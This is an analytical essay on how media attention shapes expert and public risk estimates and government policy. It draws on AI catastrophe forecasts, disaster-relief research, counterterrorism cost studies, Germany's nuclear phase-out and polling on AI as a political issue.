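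In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The table combines the median expert answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
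| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Expert estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030. A million deaths, 100 billion dollars of damage and the collapse of democratic norms would each have counted as catastrophic. A newspaper could therefore cite a real survey to report either that experts consider an AI catastrophe by 2030 likely or that they consider it very unlikely.

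The panel estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, in which an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public. If the experts are nearer the truth, coverage has not led the public to overestimate this harm.

### Forecasts that can now be scored

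Experts mostly expected too little progress in AI, whereas they should have expected too much if they had absorbed exaggerated news about it. The 2022 tournament had four questions about AI's scores on academic tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters had given them 9.7 per cent.

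The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000. General caution therefore doesn't explain their low forecasts for AI.

The newer panel has also underestimated AI progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent reliability. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, while the survey was still open. Panel member Benjamin Todd reviews other forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panellists had predicted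 a lower score, but AI scored 94 per cent by September.

Some of the largest errors concerned unsolved problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve one on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems, on the equations of fluid flow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a better forecast. Its median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Under the scoring rule that penalises a forecast by the square of its error, that answer scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25.

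Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and forecasters appear to have done better in other collections. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how prominent AI would be in the public's mind.

The panel linked AI's dangers to its abilities, although experts can underestimate one without underestimating the other. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 if progress was rapid, twice the figure with no scenario specified. If progress continues to outrun their forecasts, many panellists would have to raise their risk estimates to be consistent, regardless of media coverage.

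### What leaders rank highest

The World Economic Forum surveys leaders in business, government, academia and civil society, and publishes their ranking of global risks each January in its *Global Risks Report*. Few respondents specialise in more than one or two of the risks they rank, so headlines could influence them more than they influence AI researchers or physicians.

Infectious disease ranked tenth by impact in the January 2020 edition, which was based on answers from before Covid, and first a year later. It was sixth in the ten-year ranking of 2022 and outside the top ten in 2023. Much of the rise was justified, because a pandemic that was killing millions was bound to be among the worst events of the coming decade. The fall is more suspicious, because although Covid had become less deadly, the chance of a new pandemic had not obviously dropped. The pattern resembles the take-up of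 flood insurance, which rises after a flood and then declines.

War's ranking followed news coverage less closely. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but armed conflict between states was outside the top ten of the two-year ranking published in January 2023. It ranked fifth in 2024, third in 2025 and fifth in 2026. Respondents may have counted some of the war's effects under other risks, since the cost of living ranked first in 2023 and economic confrontation between countries ranked third.

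The harmful effects of AI got a separate entry in the 2024 edition, after a year of heavy coverage. Respondents ranked them 29th over the next two years and sixth over the next ten. In the 2026 edition they ranked 30th and fifth, so two more years of news about AI had made almost no difference. The survey for the 2026 edition took place in 2025, so its rankings do not reflect the warnings of September 2026.

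These ranks are a crude measure of concern. A risk can fall in the list because another has risen, even if nobody has become less worried about it. The Forum has also changed its questions and categories, which makes comparisons between distant years unreliable.

### Why experts disagree

Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Selection could produce much of the disagreement about risk. Suppose one in ten AI researchers puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent, the rest put it at 3 per cent, and the worried ones are 20 times as likely to work on safety. The worried ones then make up 20 of every 29 safety researchers, so the median estimate is 30 per cent in the safety field and 3 per cent in AI research as a whole, even though nobody has changed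 their mind. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed was probably an extreme case of this selection.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or perhaps only people who are already worried choose to study them. News coverage could contribute to this pattern in either case, by introducing researchers to arguments they had not heard or by drawing worried people into the field.

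Experts are often suspected of commercial bias, which could push their forecasts in either direction. A company may benefit if people believe its product is immensely powerful, and suffer if they believe it is dangerous enough to regulate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of experts in industry, academia and policy, which suggests that employers' interests have little influence on most of them. The heads of AI companies may be different, since Murphy and colleagues note that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic about recent progress, and more accurate than most other forecasters.

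Experts also disagree about how the world works, and accurate reporting about AI would not settle that quickly. In the panel's written explanations, some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others treated wars and pandemics as large risks in their own right. They also disagreed about what would follow a serious accident. Some expected it to frighten governments into imposing safeguards before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so they could consider smaller disasters likely and still give catastrophe a low probability.

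## From attention to spending, law and priorities

Governments respond to what is in the news, and the best evidence for this comes from American relief for disasters abroad.

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre, and the American networks covered the shooting but not the storm. A year earlier, when there was less competing news, they had covered an Indian storm of similar size. The US ambassador declared the earlier storm a disaster two days after it struck, and its victims received American relief, but the victims of the 1999 storm received none.

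Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), tested whether this was a coincidence, using 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The evening news covered about a tenth of these disasters, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance provided relief for about a fifth of them. Comparing the covered disasters with the rest would prove little, because a worse disaster is more likely to get both coverage and relief. They needed something that reduced coverage but was unrelated to the disaster's severity.

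"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" used the dates of the Olympic Games and a measure called news pressure, the number of minutes the networks gave to their top three stories. The 1979 peak in news pressure came during the Three Mile Island accident, and the 1995 peak came on the day of O.J. Simpson's acquittal.

A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to get coverage and 6 points less likely to get relief. When the top three stories took up 2.4 more minutes than usual, coverage fell by 4 points and relief by 3. If crowded news affects relief only by displacing coverage, then

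effect of coverage on relief = fall in the chance of relief ÷ fall in the chance of coverage

For news pressure, this ratio is 3 ÷ 4, so coverage raises the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points. The Olympics give a figure above 100 points, which is impossible and shows how imprecise the method is. Combining the two, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate the effect at 68 points, with a standard error of 25. This estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which get coverage on a quiet news day but not on a busy one. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 would have received relief in any case. Across all disasters, the average effect is probably no more than 16 points.

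The Olympic result held when Eisensee and Strömberg left out the four Games that had caused political disputes. The estimated effect of coverage also changed little when they dropped the busiest third of each year's news, although it became less precise. Both checks weaken the alternative explanation that the Olympics or a big trial distracted officials as well as journalists.

A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one at another time. The type of disaster mattered far more for coverage. The table shows how many deaths each type needed to have the same chance of appearing on the news as a volcanic eruption that killed one person, all else equal.

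| Type of disaster | Deaths needed for equal coverage |
|---|---|
| Volcano | 1 |
| Earthquake | 2 |
| Fire | 12 |
| Storm | 280 |
| Flood | 674 |
| Landslide | 882 |
| Epidemic | 1,696 |
| Drought | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 38,920 |

The paper's introduction gives a figure of 40,000 for drought, but its detailed results show that the figure is for food shortages. It is also very rough, since the data included only 38 food shortages and a change of one standard error in the food-shortage estimate would multiply or divide the figure by about five. The broad pattern is more secure, as the networks covered about a third of earthquakes and 3 per cent of food shortages. Nor is it limited to American television. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 466 news sources from 123 countries and found that foreign disaster coverage since 2016 was heavily skewed towards earthquakes, accidents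 and wildfires, and away from floods and droughts.

The relief study did not measure people's estimates of how often disasters happen. Viewers may have pressed their representatives to help, or officials may have wanted good publicity, and Eisensee and Strömberg could not tell which. Coverage can therefore change what a government does without changing anyone's frequency estimate, so Pachur's evidence that estimates of deaths barely follow the news does not show that coverage leaves policy unaffected.

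### How a fear spreads

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how a fear could grow until lawmakers have to respond to it. In an availability cascade, people voice a belief, and others who hear it more often find it more plausible and begin to voice it themselves.

Suppose a man tells his neighbours that the town's water is causing cancer. A woman who knows nothing about water believes him because he seems to know. Another neighbour hears the claim from both of them and counts two opinions, although the woman is only repeating the man's. A fourth person has doubts but says nothing at the public meeting, for fear of seeming heartless. Reporters describe a town united in alarm, and a legislator who has seen the reports proposes a law. Kuran and Sunstein call the woman's motive informational and the silent doubter's reputational. They also describe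 "availability entrepreneurs", activists who try to start such cascades to advance their cause.

Copying makes weak evidence look strong. If five neighbours each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, and each independently concludes that the water is dangerous, a listener who started out undecided should be about 99 per cent sure that it is. If the other four copied the first, she should be only 70 per cent sure.

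A cascade is hard to tell apart from ordinary learning. Many people may become worried at the same time because they have all read the same reliable report, and a critic who thinks the worry excessive can always call it a cascade afterwards. To show that a cascade occurred, a researcher would need evidence that people copied each other or hid their doubts, for instance from comparing what they say in public with what they say in private. People can also copy a true belief as easily as a false one, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that some cascades bring social benefits.

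Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, concludes that sensible law will follow statistical evidence rather than ordinary people's judgments. An online essay, *Availability Cascades*, sets out the opposing democratic view that public alarm reveals what people value. On this view, if people agree that death by shark attack is worse than death in a car crash, the government should spend more on preventing each shark death. The argument supports greater concern about some deaths than others, but it does not justify a mistaken estimate of how many people sharks kill.

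Kuran and Sunstein propose protecting civil servants from sudden public demands and giving everyone easy access to a scientific database on risks. The database would help only people who consulted it. Civil servants may have their own biases, and the economists Viscusi and Gayer collect examples of government policies that reflect behavioural and political biases.

### Ignoring the odds

Fear could also distort policy even when everyone knows the correct probability. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that when a risk arouses strong emotions, people pay little attention to how unlikely it is. In one experiment, when researchers described cancer vividly, people offered about as much to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water as to remove one ten times larger. In another, people wanted about the same payment to face a painful but harmless electric shock whether it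 was certain or had a 1 per cent chance of happening.

Suppose a voter would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death and the same amount to remove a 1-in-a-million risk. She would be paying $10 million per death prevented in the first case and $100 million in the second. If a government followed her wishes, the $100 million it spent to prevent one death from the smaller risk could have prevented ten deaths from the larger one.

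People might give the same answer for both risks because the numbers mean little to them, rather than because they are frightened. Comparing responses to vivid and plain descriptions of the same risk can help separate these explanations, since the numbers are equally small in both. Paying for peace of mind may be reasonable, because fear is unpleasant even if the disaster never comes. That is a reason to relieve the fear as cheaply as possible, perhaps with information rather than a new law.

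In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) applies the idea to terrorism, which people often fear more than statistically larger risks, and argues that the law frequently responds to that fear.

### The cost of two reactions

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have tried to calculate what the American response to terrorism bought. In 2008 Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending*, compared the rise in federal spending since 2001, $32.1 billion a year after inflation, with the number of lives it might have saved:

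cost per life saved = extra spending per year ÷ lives saved per year

Terrorists killed an average of 104 people a year in the United States from 1970 to 2001, including the victims of 11 September.

| What the extra spending achieved | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Halved the average toll (best estimate) | 52 | $617 million |
| Reduced it to zero | 104 | $309 million |
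| Stopped an attack like 11 September every six years | 500 | $64 million |

American regulators typically accept $1 million to $10 million per life saved. For the counterterrorism spending to meet the $10 million limit on the best estimate, a death from terrorism would have to count as much as 62 other deaths. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested counting it as two. Conversable Economist's *Putting Terrorism Risks in Context* (2014) grants that there may be a case for spending more against terrorism than against other risks, but not for unlimited spending. The same money could also save far more lives elsewhere. Stewart and Mueller cite estimates that working smoke alarms in every home would save 890 lives a year for $178 million.

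These figures leave out weapons of mass destruction. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, include them in a later calculation, which asks how many attacks there would have to be without any counterterrorism measures for the spending to break even:

attacks per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

They now put the increase in spending at $75 billion a year and assume that it halves the risk. The spending would then break even if, without it, there were 300 attacks a year like the Boston Marathon bombing, which they estimate at $500 million each, or three attacks like 11 September every four years. Both rates seem wildly implausible. But an atomic bomb at Grand Central Station in New York might cost $5 trillion, so the spending would break even if there were otherwise one such attack every 33 years.

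Mueller and Stewart think terrorists are very unlikely to carry out a nuclear attack, and a chance of 3 per cent a year seems far too high. But no record can settle the matter, and a person who believed the figure and thought the spending would halve the risk should approve of the spending. Much of the work of preventing a nuclear attack takes place abroad, however, outside the budget that Stewart and Mueller costed in 2008, so the nuclear risk is a weak defence of searching bags at American airports.

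It is also unclear how much of the spending was due to the news. The share of Americans who called international terrorism a critical threat rose by only 7 points, from 84 per cent at the end of 1998 to 91 per cent after the 2001 attacks, while federal spending on homeland security nearly tripled by 2007. The attacks themselves gave officials a reason to spend more, regardless of news coverage.

Germany's reaction to the Fukushima accident in March 2011 had the hidden effect of increasing deaths from air pollution. About 250,000 people protested against nuclear power in the following weeks, and by May the government had decided to close all 17 of the country's reactors by 2022, eight of them immediately. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data to predict how each power plant would have run if the reactors had stayed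 open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, which cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. In an earlier version, they had put the total at $12 billion.

If a severe reactor accident would cost €200 billion, closing the reactors would break even only if it prevented one such accident every 25 to 67 years. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

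Nevertheless, 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Deschenes (2022) suggests in *Out of phase* that the risk of an accident is easy to see, particularly for people who lived through Chernobyl, but a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular power station. This is plausible, but Jarvis and colleagues did not measure news coverage. Opposition to nuclear power in Germany also dates from the 1970s, and an earlier government had planned to close every reactor by 2022. Chancellor Merkel's government postponed the last closures into the 2030s, then restored the 2022 date after Fukushima. Some of the older reactors might therefore have closed during these years anyway.

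Two expensive cases cannot show whether governments generally respond to news coverage, since critics naturally choose expensive cases. Pilar and colleagues made a broader comparison of the underlying causes of American deaths with coverage, policy and funding. Such a comparison can show that a government neglects a major cause of death, but not that newspapers caused the neglect. Tobacco received the least coverage of the causes they compared, yet governments tax cigarettes heavily and ban smoking in many public places, so strict laws can apparently survive without much news about the harm they prevent.

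### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* discusses it as an example of critics' view that existential risk gets too much attention. If these critics are right, coverage of a possible AI catastrophe could do harm by drawing attention away from problems such as biased algorithms and fake videos, even if the risk of catastrophe is real.

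*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times. One group read five items about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none.

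The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

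The two changes for existential harm and the February change for immediate harm were the only ones still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The fall of 0.42 in May narrowly missed significance. It is the only sign of distraction in the table, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

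The headlines therefore made people take catastrophe more seriously without making them take present harms less seriously. But people can rate every worry as serious on a rating scale, whereas airtime, parliamentary time and regulators' budgets are limited. Limited airtime is why the Olympics could displace an Indian flood from the evening news. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether institutions shift their attention, money and expertise.

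*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the claim that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. Critics blame this talk for hype and investment in AI, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk increased investment, that would not show that anyone neglected present harms as a result. A direct test would compare the hearings, enforcement cases and research grants devoted to present harms before and after surges in coverage of extinction.

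### A fear few people vote on

Fear of extinction has not so far made AI a political priority for most American voters. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

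Voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were only slightly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. About 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely, and 25 per cent thought so but did not put AI in their top two issues, which leaves only about 2 per cent who did both. So about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of everyone else (about 4 in 73).

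A voter can care about AI and still rank prices and health care above it, so the headline's "don't care" goes too far. Some may think no politician can do anything about extinction. Others may have used "likely" to mean "possible", as some of YouGov's respondents apparently did.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy groups, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned about nearer harms such as losing their jobs. In a discussion of The Argument's poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue. The poll predates the warnings of September 2026, so it cannot show whether they made AI a leading issue.

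### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, about two weeks after those warnings began, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

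The order of events rules out very little. The signing of the accord cannot have caused the mid-September warnings, which came before it, although people in the industry may have known that negotiations were under way. Quinnipiac University published its poll the day after the signing, so the published results cannot have influenced the accord, but earlier polls could have.

The dates fit several explanations. The warnings might have frightened the public, who then put pressure on the White House. Officials might have listened to the people giving the warnings and ignored the public. Both the warnings and the accord might have been responses to that summer's incidents with AI agents. Companies can also have their own reasons to sign voluntary commitments, such as heading off a binding law.

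Dated drafts of the accord would help show what the coverage changed. If the main commitments were already in an August draft, the September coverage can have affected only the timing or the final wording. Eisensee and Strömberg could estimate the effect of coverage because they had thousands of disasters, some of which happened to coincide with the Olympics. There was only one accord, and there was no similar country for comparison where a big sporting event kept the warnings off the news.

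### The case for acting while people are paying attention

For a neglected risk, the alternative to policy that follows the news may be no action at all. Critics usually compare such policy with an ideal government that funds each programme according to the harm it prevents. Sunstein writes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that for neglected risks the availability heuristic "can be the solution, not the problem", because people are more likely to protect themselves after a reminder that things can go wrong, as American homeowners did after news of distant floods.

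The argument matters most for disasters that have never happened, if Wiener is right that societies neglect them. Suppose a disaster would cost $5 trillion and has a 0.2 per cent chance each year. A law that halved that chance would save $5 billion a year on average. If legislators consider the subject only during a scare, and scares come 20 years apart, missing one costs an average of $100 billion. The law would save just as much if a misleading news story had caused the scare.

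The calculation depends on the 0.2 per cent figure, which no record can confirm. If the true figure is 0.0002 per cent, the law is worth only $5 million a year and may cost more than it saves. Supporters of almost any precaution could defend it by choosing a high enough probability. Supporters of counterterrorism spending, for example, could assume an atomic bomb attack on New York every 33 years.

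Laws also tend to outlast the attention that produced them. This helps when the law is good, because a household may let its flood insurance lapse once it stops thinking about floods, while a building code stays in force. But it also means that a hasty decision can do harm for years. German coal plants were still replacing the lost nuclear output in 2019, eight years after the protests.

Much therefore depends on which measures are ready when people start paying attention. After 11 September 2001, the United States introduced stronger cockpit doors and a much more expensive system for screening passengers and bags. Stewart and Mueller think the doors, at a modest cost, may have done more for airline security than the screening.
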